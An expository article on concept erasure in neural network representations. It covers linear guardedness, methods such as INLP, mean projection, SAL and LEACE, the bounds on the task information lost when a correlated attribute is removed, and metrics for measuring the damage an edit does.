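# Loss of task-relevant information when a concept is erased from a model's representations

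## What concept erasure removes and what else can go with it

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that edit a neural network's internal vectors so that a classifier can no longer use them to predict a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech. Erasing one attribute usually affects others, because a network stores many properties of a text in the same few hundred numbers. The edit can weaken properties that a classifier, or the network itself, still needs. Part of this loss comes from correlations in the data and part from the erasure method.

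### Representations, probes and directions

A language model turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. BERT, for example, computes 768 numbers for a short document. Suppose the documents are short biographies, each labeled with the person's gender and profession. An engineer wants a program that predicts profession from the representation without using gender. Gender is then the target concept, the attribute to erase, and predicting profession is the main task, which should still work after the erasure.

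To test whether the representations encode gender, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the gender label from the vectors. A linear probe multiplies each of a vector's 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "woman" or "man" depending on whether the sum is above or below a threshold. The weights also form a vector, and the prediction depends only on how far a biography's representation lies along that vector's direction.

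Projection takes a direction out. In the notation that Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) use in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, p is a representation, w is a vector of length one, and the projected point is

p_w = p − (p · w)w.

The product p · w measures how far p lies along w. After the subtraction, every biography has a value of zero along w, so the probe with those weights gives the same answer for all of them. The subtraction leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged, but it removes anything else that varied along w together with gender. If nurses and surgeons also differ on average in that direction, the projection shrinks the difference between them. The rank of an edit is the number of independent directions it sets to a constant, which here is one.

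### Linear guardedness

A single projection disables one probe, but a newly trained probe may still find gender along another direction of the edited vectors. Erasure methods therefore aim for a stronger condition, linear guardedness, in which no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) measures "better" by accuracy, compared with always guessing the most common class. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) instead compares against a classifier that ignores the representation and predicts each label in proportion to its frequency.

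Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues later proved in *LEACE* (2023) that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean representation, which is easy to check. In the example, the average vector of the women's biographies must equal that of the men's. One half of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average output over a group equals its output on the group's average vector, so two groups with the same average vector get the same average output.

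That theorem applies to prediction measured by convex losses, such as cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. It does not cover accuracy, which can give a different result when the data contain outliers. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who count misclassified points, describe arrangements in which a few extreme points pull a class mean away from most of the class. A projection can then make the class means coincide while a straight boundary still separates most of the points.

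Other classifiers can also recover much of a concept after linear guardedness is achieved. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) aims for full independence, a stricter condition in which the edited representation carries no information about the concept. Guardedness is also a property of a whole dataset, so a linear probe that fails on all the biographies together may still succeed on those of nurses alone.

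### Four linear methods

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, trains a linear probe for the concept, projects out the direction the probe uses, and repeats both steps on the edited vectors until new probes fail to predict the concept or a set number of rounds is complete. Each round removes one direction if the concept has two values, and can remove several if it has more.

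Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced mean projection as a more efficient replacement that doesn't require training a probe. It computes the average representation of each class and projects out the direction between the averages, which makes them equal. A concept with n classes needs n − 1 projections, so two classes need only one.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL computes the covariance between each coordinate of the representation and the concept labels, uses a standard matrix decomposition to rank directions by the strength of that covariance, and projects out the strongest. It achieves linear guardedness if it removes every direction that covaries with the labels. Belrose and colleagues showed that, for a two-valued concept coded as a single number, SAL is mathematically the same edit as mean projection.

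Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) achieves linear guardedness with an affine edit, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. Of all the affine edits that achieve it, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the representations. Unlike SAL, it accounts for correlations among the coordinates, so it can remove the same link to the concept while moving the vectors less.

### Why researchers erase concepts

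One purpose of concept erasure is to keep a classifier from using an attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues consider hiring and loan decisions, which should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. Their procedure trains a network for the main task, applies INLP to the vectors that enter its last layer, and then retrains only that layer on the edited vectors. They warn that this kind of obliviousness to an attribute correlates with common measures of fairness but does not guarantee fairness by those measures. For this purpose, the engineer wants main-task accuracy to fall as little as possible.

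The other purpose of erasure is to learn whether a model relies on a concept. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, proposed removing the information and observing how the model's behavior changes. They found that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property for its main task. Researchers running such an experiment look for a drop in performance, but only the part caused by the concept's absence is evidence that the model relies on it, and the rest is collateral loss.

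Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on BERT, which predicted words with 94.12% accuracy before any edit. When they used INLP to erase syntactic dependencies, the labels for how each word relates grammatically to the others, accuracy fell to 8.74%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions, a random-erasure control, lowered accuracy even more, to 4.67%, so the INLP result is not evidence that BERT uses dependency information. With mean projection, accuracy was 79.49%, against 93.98% for its random control. That gap of about 14 points is far better evidence that BERT uses the erased information, although the control cannot rule out damage to features that correlate with it.

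### The Bias in Bios and DIAL datasets

The biographies in the running example are real. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues collected them from the web in 2019 for the dataset Bias in Bios, in which each text has a gender label and one of 28 profession labels. Ravfogel and colleagues used 393,423 of them. Men make up 53.7% of the subjects, and professors, the largest profession, account for 30%, according to Akbari and colleagues. Always guessing the most common label therefore scores 53.7% on gender and 30% on profession, so accuracies on this dataset are meaningful only relative to those baselines. Gender and profession are also linked. With BERT representations, the difference between a classifier's success rates for women and for men in a profession had a correlation of 0.883 with the share of women in that profession.

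DIAL consists of tweets that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues gathered in 2016. Its "race" label distinguishes African-American English from Standard American English, so in practice it is a label of dialect. Researchers use two versions:

| Dataset | Main task | Classes of the main task | Race label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Sentiment | happy or sad, judged by emoji | 54.57% / 45.43% | 36.93% African-American English, 63.07% Standard American English |
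| DIAL-Mention | whether the tweet mentions another user | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

Experimenters can set the correlation between race and sentiment in the sentiment data by choosing which tweets to include. At the 80% setting, African-American English makes up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. At 50%, the two labels are unrelated. In Bias in Bios, by contrast, the correlation comes from the web text used to build the dataset.

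### Why performance falls after erasure

A lower score on the main task can have four causes, and a single accuracy figure does not separate them.

The model may have used the erased concept itself to perform the task. For example, knowing whether a noun or a determiner belongs in a gap helps predict the missing word. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech labels from BERT with mean projection, accuracy on determiners (words like "the") fell by about 68 percentage points, while accuracy on verbs did not fall. The percentages are consistent with only a few dozen determiners in the test, so the exact size of the drop may be unreliable. Amnesic probing is designed to detect this kind of loss, and a gentler erasure method cannot prevent it without leaving some of the concept in place.

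Useful features may correlate with the concept, so erasing the concept can affect them too. Ravfogel and colleagues report that INLP lowered sentiment accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.75 on the balanced version of the tweet data, but from 0.84 to 0.67 at the 80% setting. Some of the second drop has the previous cause. In the skewed data, race had become a clue to sentiment, which probably raised the unedited classifier's score, and erasure removed that clue. Yet 0.67 is also well below the 0.75 that remained after erasure on balanced data, which suggests that information about sentiment was lost too. Akbari and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own nonlinear method, which brought the accuracy of race probes down to 55%. Sentiment accuracy fell from 75.38% to 74.53% on balanced data and from 72.37% to 57.82% at the 80% setting. How much of this loss correlation makes unavoidable for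 any method is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on how strict the erasure must be.

A method may also remove more directions than it needs to. For gender in the BERT biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP with 300 classifiers, each of which removes one direction, where mean projection would remove only one in total. The gap persists for concepts with many classes. On the part-of-speech and dependency labels, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues applied between 240 and 779 projections with INLP and between 12 and 45 with mean projection or LEACE. Removing the extra directions seems to act much like removing random ones. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one mean projection followed by random projections had the same overall effects on word vectors as INLP's long series. INLP even raised the agreement between the word vectors and human judgments of word similarity, and random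 projections produced the same improvement. Removing unneeded directions therefore changes the representations in uncontrolled ways, which may help one measure and hurt another.

Finally, accuracy may fall because the edited vectors differ from those the later parts of the system were trained on. In an experiment by Belrose and colleagues on the biographies, the profession accuracy of a frozen classifier, trained only on the original representations, fell from 79.3% before LEACE to 77.3% after it. Refitting the classifier, which means training it again on the edited representations, raised accuracy to 78.1%. The information needed to recover those 0.8 points was still in the vectors, but the old weights were a poor match for them. Shao and colleagues likewise caution that SAL and other methods can perform worse when the downstream classifier is not retrained.

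Inside a language model, the mismatch is harder to repair because the layers above the edit normally stay frozen, and a change at one layer alters the input to every later layer. Belrose and colleagues, who erase a concept at all layers, therefore fit the edits in order from the first layer to the last, each on vectors that already carry the earlier edits. Edits fitted separately on the unedited model may not fully erase the concept when applied together. Fitting them in order solves that problem but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the later layers still have to process vectors that differ from those they were trained on.

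## Loss that follows from correlation, whatever the method

The amount of loss that correlation makes unavoidable depends on how strict the erasure must be, and on whether "loss" means lost information of any kind or lost accuracy on the main task. For example, suppose a is the target concept and y is the label of the main task. Each is +1 or −1 equally often, and the two agree in 80% of examples. The tweet data at the 80% setting have roughly this structure, with dialect as a and sentiment as y.

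### Total information and task information

Information theory measures both kinds of loss in bits. The entropy H(X) of a representation X is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify X. The conditional entropy H(X | A) is the average number still needed when the concept A is already known. The mutual information I(Z; X) = H(X) − H(X | Z) is the average number of questions that knowing an edited representation Z eliminates.

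Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, describe each representation Z by I(Y; Z), its information about the main-task label Y, and I(A; Z), its information about the concept A. Ideally, Z contains everything about Y and nothing about A, but they point out that this may be impossible when Y and A depend on each other. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, instead measure I(Z; X), the total information Z contains about the original vector X. They don't assume a particular task, since a company that shares edited vectors with its customers may not know which tasks the vectors will be used for.

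Their bound follows from counting the same information in two ways. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Z; X) + I(Z; A | X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A),

because each side equals the information that Z carries about X and A together. The eraser computes Z from X alone, so for someone who knows X, Z adds nothing about A, and I(Z; A | X) = 0. Full independence means that I(Z; A) = 0. What remains is

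I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A).

A fully independent Z can therefore retain only information that distinguishes examples within the same class. The two sides are equal when Z and the concept label together identify X exactly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) bases a training objective on this condition. The network learns to reconstruct X from Z and the concept label, while a penalty discourages dependence between Z and the label.

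The unavoidable loss is H(X) − H(X | A), which equals I(X; A) and is at most H(A). If no vector occurs in more than one class, the loss is exactly H(A). For a balanced two-valued concept that is one bit, often a tiny share of the information in X. If the 393,423 biographies all had different vectors and were equally likely, identifying one would take 18.6 bits, and erasing gender would lose just under one bit.

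One bit can still be all the information the main task requires. If y always equaled a, a Z fully independent of a would contain no information about y, however many other bits it retained.

### The erasure funnel

An engineer may accept some leakage in exchange for more information. Chowdhury and colleagues describe this trade with the erasure funnel, a function that Flavio Calmon and colleagues had studied under the name "privacy funnel". For each amount u of retained information, the funnel ε(u) is the smallest leakage I(Z; A) that any edit with I(Z; X) ≥ u can achieve. It lies between two lines:

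max{0, u − H(X | A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A; X) / H(X).

The lower line comes from the same chain rule. Because Z can carry at most H(X | A) bits about X within the classes, every retained bit beyond that amount must be information about A. The upper line comes from an edit that outputs X unchanged with probability q and a blank otherwise. This edit retains q · H(X) bits about X and leaks q · I(A; X) bits about A, so leakage grows in proportion to the information retained.

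In the running example, let X be the pair (a, y). Identifying a takes 1 bit, and identifying y once a is known takes another 0.72 bits, so H(X) = 1.72 and H(X | A) = 0.72. The lower line allows an edit to retain up to 0.72 bits without leaking anything about a. An edit that retains 1.2 bits must leak at least 0.48 bits about a, and the pass-or-blank edit would leak 0.70 bits while retaining the same amount.

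### When an edit can reach the bound

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible vectors and concept values, that different classes never share a vector, and that there are more vectors than classes. They defend finiteness with the example of word embeddings, since a language has finitely many words. The inequality holds even if classes share vectors, but assuming they don't makes the loss equal to H(A) and lets the eraser determine a vector's class from the vector alone.

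Under these assumptions, an edit can reach the bound if the vectors in each class have the same list of probabilities, even though the vectors themselves differ. Take two classes with two equally likely vectors each. The eraser sends one vector from each class to a shared output z₁ and the other two to z₂. Both classes then produce z₁ and z₂ equally often, so the output contains no information about the class, and anyone who knows the class can still recover the original vector. Chowdhury and colleagues call such edits perfect erasure functions.

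In the running example, the same recipe retains 0.72 bits, the most that the bound allows, but destroys all the information about the task. The label y equals a in 80% of cases, whichever value a takes. The recipe matches values with equal probabilities, so it pairs (a, y) = (+1, +1) with (−1, −1), and (+1, −1) with (−1, +1). The edited representation then records only whether a and y agree. Because y is +1 in exactly half of the cases where they agree and half of those where they don't, a classifier for y can do no better than guess.

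When classes have different lists of probabilities, a randomized edit can still reach the bound. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the bound is out of reach in this case, which is correct only for edits without randomness. Suppose class A splits 50/50 between two vectors and class B splits 75/25. The eraser can use three outputs with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% in both classes. In class A, it sends the first vector to output 1 and the second to output 2 or 3 with equal probability. In class B, it sends the more common vector to output 1 two-thirds of the time and to output 2 otherwise, and it sends the rarer vector to output 3. The output is then independent of the class, and the output and class together still identify the vector.

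Chowdhury and colleagues tested their functions on synthetic three-dimensional vectors, with 10,000 samples per class. When the classes had matching probabilities, the functions reached the bound with no measured leakage. INLP and LEACE retained much of the information but leaked the concept. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, erased the concept well but retained far less information than the bound allows, so the methods themselves caused much of the loss. These estimates depend on classifiers, which can miss information. The new method also assumes a finite set of vectors, which this test provided. For real embeddings, Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate the distributions from samples.

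### Continuous representations

Neural networks produce continuous vectors, and an invertible edit of a continuous vector retains infinitely many bits. H(X | A) is therefore no longer useful as a bound, but the condition for reaching the bound still makes sense. *MUtE* (Maximum Utility-preserving Erasure; Saillenfest, 2026) restates that condition in two parts. The edited vectors must have the same distribution in every class, and within each class the edit must be a diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse), so that anyone who knows the class can undo it. For example, if two classes form bell-shaped clouds of equal shape, shifting them to the same center is enough.

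This theory assumes that every class has some probability of producing a vector in any region, so the classes overlap. Each class has its own erasure map, but where classes overlap, the vector alone doesn't determine which map to apply. Saillenfest first assumes an ideal predictor that is always right about the class, then replaces it with a trained classifier that makes mistakes. Each round of the practical method rotates the vectors and reshapes each coordinate's distribution toward a bell curve, separately for each predicted class. Misclassified vectors receive the wrong map, and Saillenfest shows that these errors prevent exact convergence to a common distribution. In two synthetic tests, probe accuracy fell from 94% and 81% to chance after 20 rounds, while the misclassified points moved roughly opposite to the direction their true class required.

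Infinitely many edits satisfy the two-part condition. Saillenfest favors those in which changing an example's class shifts its vector along the line between the class averages. Many concepts in language models appear roughly as such shifts. The choice of edit matters for the main task, because the edit that recorded only whether a and y agree also met its version of the condition.

### A ceiling on task accuracy

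A bound on main-task accuracy needs no assumption about the vectors at all. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved it for any classifier whose predictions are independent of the concept, which includes every classifier that sees only a fully independent representation. Let p₊ and p₋ be the shares of examples with y = +1 in the groups a = +1 and a = −1, and let e₊ and e₋ be the classifier's error rates in those groups. Then

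e₊ + e₋ ≥ |p₊ − p₋|.

The proof is short. By independence, the classifier predicts +1 equally often in both groups, at some rate q. If a group's true rate is p₊ and the classifier predicts +1 at rate q, it must be wrong on at least |p₊ − q| of that group. The same holds for the other group, so

e₊ + e₋ ≥ |p₊ − q| + |q − p₋| ≥ |p₊ − p₋|,

where the last step is the triangle inequality.

In the running example p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.2, so the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.6. Because the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is at least 30% and the accuracy is at most 70%. At least one group has an error rate of 30% or more.

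An edit can reach this ceiling. It has three outputs, "plus", "middle" and "minus", which make up 20%, 60% and 20% of each group:

| Group | y = +1 | y = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = +1 | 80% of the group: 20% to "plus", 60% to "middle", at random | 20% of the group: all to "minus" |
| a = −1 | 20% of the group: all to "plus" | 80% of the group: 60% to "middle", 20% to "minus", at random |

An output of "plus" means y = +1, "minus" means y = −1, and "middle" means the two labels are equally likely. A classifier is therefore right on the 40% of examples with output "plus" or "minus" and on half of the other 60%, for an accuracy of 70%. The output and the group together still determine (a, y), so this edit retains 0.72 bits, the same as the edit that left accuracy at 50%.

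Measured accuracy can be far below the ceiling. At the 80% setting, sentiment accuracy was 57.82% after erasure with the method of Akbari and colleagues. If the test tweets had the same skew, the ceiling was about 70%, but accuracy was only 72.37% even before erasure. The inequality doesn't show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from difficult tweets and how much from an imperfect method.

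In their own experiment, Zhao and Gordon trained networks on US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the concept to erase. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, so the floor under independence is the difference between these rates, 0.197. To push gender out of the representation, they added an adversary, a second network trained to predict gender from the last hidden layer, and penalized the main network when the adversary succeeded.

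| Weight of the penalty | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Difference in rates of positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

At weight 5, changing the predictions for 3.2% of one group would have made the rates equal. This would have raised the sum of errors by at most 0.032, to at most 0.327. The changed predictions would themselves be a representation fully independent of gender, so an eraser with access to gender could have met the strictest standard with a lower sum of errors than the network's 0.360 at weight 50. At least 0.033 of that 0.360 therefore came from the training procedure.

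Zhao and Gordon show that when predictions are only approximately independent of group, the lower bound on error falls by the remaining difference in positive prediction rates between the groups. The inequality also weights both groups equally, so overall accuracy can stay high if the errors fall on a small group. In the census data, women are 32.7% of the sample, so a classifier could in principle make all the forced errors on women and have an overall error rate of only 6.4%.

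This minimum loss comes specifically from requiring independence. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations (2019)* notes that a different fairness requirement, equal error rates in both groups, allows a perfect classifier even when the groups' base rates differ.

When only some of the useful information overlaps with the concept, the forced loss can be confined to that part. Simai and colleagues simulated this with three independent random numbers and a four-valued concept that depended on only one of them. They increased the dependence from zero until that number determined the concept. At every strength, a probe for the concept on the edited vectors had accuracy near the 25% expected by chance. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the related one became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew. The simulation used 16-dimensional synthetic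 vectors in which the overlap sits in a single known coordinate, a much cleaner arrangement than in a language model.

### The cost of linear guardedness

Linear guardedness is a weaker requirement, and neither H(X | A) nor the 70% ceiling applies to it. Let the representation be x = (a, s), where s = y + noise. The average of s is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the group a = +1 and −0.6 in the other group.

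After an affine edit, every coordinate has the form w₁a + w₂s plus a constant. Its averages in the two groups differ unless w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0. Equal averages are exactly what linear guardedness requires, so every coordinate must be a multiple of

v = y + noise − 0.6a.

LEACE replaces s with this number, and mean projection replaces it with a rescaled copy of the number. No affine eraser that achieves linear guardedness can preserve more information, so the loss in this example is the same for all of them.

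Without noise, v has four possible values:

| a | y | Share of examples | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| −1 | +1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | −0.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 10% | −1.6 |

The sign of v gives y with 100% accuracy. A nonlinear probe can also recover a perfectly, because a has the same sign as v when v is ±0.4 and the opposite sign when v is ±1.6. The edit has therefore lost no information, yet a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns nothing about a. This protection is incomplete when measured by accuracy, since a threshold at zero recovers y, which agrees with a 80% of the time. Any representation that reveals y completely must reveal this much about a, so making the representation fully independent of a has to limit task accuracy.

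Noise changes the result. Suppose it is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Before erasure, the best classifier uses both coordinates. It knows that y probably agrees with a, so it predicts +1 when s is above −0.173a rather than above zero. (The evidence from s, in log odds, is 8s, and the evidence from a is 1.386a; they cancel at that point.) Its accuracy is

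0.8 · Φ(1.173/0.5) + 0.2 · Φ(0.827/0.5) = 0.8 · 0.9905 + 0.2 · 0.9509 ≈ 98.3%.

After erasure, the best classifier predicts the sign of v. The 80% of examples where a and y agree are centered 0.4 from zero, and the other 20% are centered 1.6 from zero. The accuracy is

0.8 · Φ(0.4/0.5) + 0.2 · Φ(1.6/0.5) = 0.8 · 0.788 + 0.2 · 0.999 ≈ 83.0%.

Very little of the 15-point drop comes from losing a as a clue, since a classifier that used s alone would still score Φ(2), or 97.7%. The other 14.7 points come from subtracting 0.6a, which changes the examples' distances from the decision threshold (their margins). For the typical examples, where a and y agree, the margin shrinks from 2 standard deviations of the noise to 0.8, and the error rate rises from about 2% to 21%. For the atypical ones, the margin grows to 3.2, but most of them were already classified correctly, so their accuracy improves little.

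The same correlation can therefore cost almost nothing or a great deal, depending on how cleanly the representation separates the task's classes:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Best accuracy before erasure | Best accuracy after linear erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.3% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 88.8% | 71.3% |

A classifier can score highly before erasure and still have narrow margins. At a noise level of 0.5, the original classifier is wrong less than 2% of the time, but its typical examples are close enough to the threshold that a shift of 0.6 pushes many across it. Retraining cannot recover the lost accuracy, because 83.0% is the best any classifier can do with v.

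### Which distribution the bounds describe

One objection is that the loss seems avoidable if the correlation comes from the sample or the model rather than from the people or texts that the data represent. Whether it is avoidable depends on the source of the correlation and on where the edit has to work.

For large datasets, the weakest version of the objection is that the correlation arose by chance. If a and y were unrelated and balanced in the population, their correlation in a random sample of n examples would typically be about 1/√n. That is 0.1 for 100 examples but 0.0016 for 393,423 biographies, compared with 0.6 in the running example. With a small sample, an eraser may well remove task-relevant information because of a correlation that doesn't exist in the population. Zhao, Dan and colleagues and Simai and colleagues both state their guarantees for the population and don't address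 these finite-sample effects.

The way researchers collect the data, such as the choice of tweets in the sentiment experiments, is a more serious concern, because a larger sample does not correct it. Suppose an engineer fits a linear eraser to data with 80% agreement, then uses it on a population where a and y are unrelated. The eraser still subtracts 0.6a. With noise of 0.5, the best accuracy on y is

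0.5 · Φ(0.8) + 0.5 · Φ(3.2) ≈ 89.4%,

whereas an eraser fitted to the new population would leave s untouched and allow 97.7%. The misfitted edit also fails to erase, because the groups' averages of v now differ by 1.2. Here the objection is right that the 8-point loss was avoidable.

Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting examples so that the groups have equal rates of y while the representation is learned. This removes the forced loss on the weighted data, but the guarantee does not hold in the population where the system will run if agreement there is 80%. An eraser fitted to the balanced data leaves s unchanged, and in the real population the averages of s differ by 1.2 between the groups. The inequality involves only the rates of y in each group, so it holds whether the correlation reflects a cause, a history of discrimination or a quirk of record-keeping, as long as the correlation is present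 in the population where the predictions must be both independent and accurate.

A model can also link two labels, a and y, that are independent in the data. Suppose the network computes x = (a, y + 0.6a + noise). The group-error floor is zero, and linear erasure subtracts 0.6a and recovers y + noise without any loss of task accuracy. But if the network provides only the single number y + 0.6a + noise, a linear eraser must set it to a constant, which removes all information about y. No affine edit of this representation can avoid that loss, although a different representation of the same texts could.

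The total-information bound applies to the joint distribution of the concept and the vectors, and it can be misleading when a finite dataset is treated as that distribution. For example, an edit that paired each woman's biography with an arbitrary man's would keep nearly all of the 18.6 bits needed to identify a training example. But it could scramble the professions, and it would give no rule for editing biographies outside the training set.

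## How the damage is measured

The bounds above describe the best possible edit. Researchers measure the damage from a particular edit by how far it moved the representations and how much less useful it made them.

### The size of an edit

If r(X) is the edited version of a representation X, the mean squared distance is the average squared length of the change:

E‖r(X) − X‖².

For a projection that removes one direction from vectors whose average is zero, this equals their variance along that direction. This ordinary (Euclidean) version therefore depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most. The Mahalanobis version is

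E[(r(X) − X)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r(X) − X)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. It expresses each change relative to the normal variation in that direction. The proof in *LEACE* shows that the method's edit minimizes both versions at once. The Mahalanobis distance of that edit always equals its rank, however much variance the erased directions had. An orthogonal projection of the same rank can have a larger one.

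The rank of an edit does not show what the removed directions contained, and the number of projections is a poor estimate of that rank. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues erased dependency labels with INLP, they made 779 projections on vectors with only 768 coordinates, and the rank of their test data fell by 629. Many of the projections must have removed directions that earlier ones had already covered. Measured rank can also be misleading. In one test it rose by 17 after a mean projection, although a projection cannot raise the true rank. They measured rank with NumPy, which counts the directions along which the data spread more than a cutoff. By default, the cutoff shrinks with the largest spread, so removing a dominant direction may have lowered it enough for NumPy to count some directions with very small spread.

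Cosine similarity compares the directions of the original and edited vectors:

cos(x, r(x)) = x · r(x) / (‖x‖ ‖r(x)‖).

A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. After an orthogonal projection, the squared cosine is the share of the vector's squared length that survives. In the same dependency experiment, removing 41 random directions left an average cosine of 0.97, so about 94% of the squared length survived. Removing the 41 mean-projection directions left an average cosine of 0.83, or about 69% of the squared length. Cosine similarity doesn't change if only a vector's length changes. It also stays near 1 if all the vectors share a large common component, even when the edit erases most of the differences between them, which a classifier uses.

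None of these measures shows whether a task has suffered. Suppose the representation of a product review has three unrelated coordinates, each positive or negative equally often. The sentiment coordinate is ±1, the length coordinate is ±7.07 for long and short reviews, and a third, for the review's language, is ±7. The total variance is 1 + 50 + 49 = 100. An engineer who needs to predict sentiment sets one coordinate to zero:

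| Deleted coordinate | Share of variance | Mean squared distance | Mahalanobis distance | Rank | Cosine | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 100% → 50% |
| length | 50% | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 100% → 100% |

Both edits have the same rank and Mahalanobis distance, but the harmless edit looks far worse by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. That edit is harmless only for this task, and the result would be reversed if the task were to predict length.

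### Task accuracy and control concepts

Main-task accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier labels correctly. The difference in accuracy between a classifier refit after the edit and one kept frozen estimates the loss from mismatch between the frozen classifier and the edited representations. But a refit classifier can use only the information its type can learn, so a linear one misses anything the edit has left in a nonlinear form.

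Refitting can also undo part of what the engineer wanted from the erasure. *LEACE* reports a fairness measure for the biographies, based on the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in a profession whom the classifier assigns to it. The measure takes the difference between women's and men's rates in each profession and combines the differences over all n professions:

gap = √[(1/n) Σ (TPR for women − TPR for men)²].

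Erasure lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 when the classifier was kept frozen. Refitting the classifier recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but raised the gap to 0.158. Linear guardedness does not prevent this increase, because it can hold across the whole dataset without holding within each profession.

Average accuracy can hide a loss that falls on a few people. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, where a group usually combines a main-task label with a concept value, such as female surgeons. In the example from the previous section with a noise level of 0.5, average accuracy fell from 98.3% to 83.0% and worst-group accuracy from 95.1% to 78.8%. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show that the worst-off examples changed after erasure, from the 20% in which concept and task label disagreed to the 80% in which they agreed. It is also noisy when groups are small. With 50 examples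 in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is almost 6 points, and the lowest of many such estimates will tend to be too low.

Rare labels cause a similar problem even without a second attribute. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained models to count open brackets in Python code, where a few counts account for most positions. Overall accuracy differed by up to 55 points from balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each label.

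To check for losses outside the main task, researchers train probes for control concepts. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, which introduces a nonlinear eraser, define surgicality as

ΔY = Y_edit − Y_clean,

the accuracy of a control probe on the edited vectors minus its accuracy on the originals. A perfectly surgical edit has a value near zero. For gender in the biographies, their control concept is profession. For photographs of faces with 40 labeled attributes, they average over the five attributes that correlate most with the target, and separately over the five that correlate least. When the target is "male", the most correlated control is wearing lipstick, with a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value. An average over five controls can stay almost level while one of them loses several points.

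### Measures for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Cross-entropy measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. In bits per byte, it is

−(1/B) Σ log₂ q(token | preceding text),

where q is the model's probability, the sum runs over all tokens, and B is the length of the text in bytes. Plain English letters take one byte each. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. Training software usually reports natural-log units per token. A loss of 2 in those units, on text with four bytes per token, is 2/(4 × 0.693) = 0.72 bits per byte. A useful reference point is the score of a model that knows only how often each token occurs. An edited model that does worse than this would do better to ignore the context.

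Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the most probable token is the correct one. It is easy to interpret, but it doesn't reflect a loss of confidence in the correct token unless another token becomes the most probable. Its meaning also depends on the input. In *Amnesic Probing*, BERT's accuracy before any edit is about 94% when the input includes the word to be predicted and about 57% when a mask hides it. In the unmasked setting, a drop may reflect damage to copying rather than to prediction from context.

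Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original probabilities p with the edited ones q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)],

with the sum over all tokens w. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it requires no correct answers. For that reason it cannot distinguish harm from improvement. Suppose only two words are possible and the first is correct:

| Probability of the correct word | Top-1 prediction | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
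|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.90 | stays correct | 0.74 → 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 → 0.51 | stays correct | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | becomes wrong | 0.97 → 1.03 | 0.001 |

The largest KL divergence belongs to the edit that improved the prediction, and the smallest to the only one that made it wrong.

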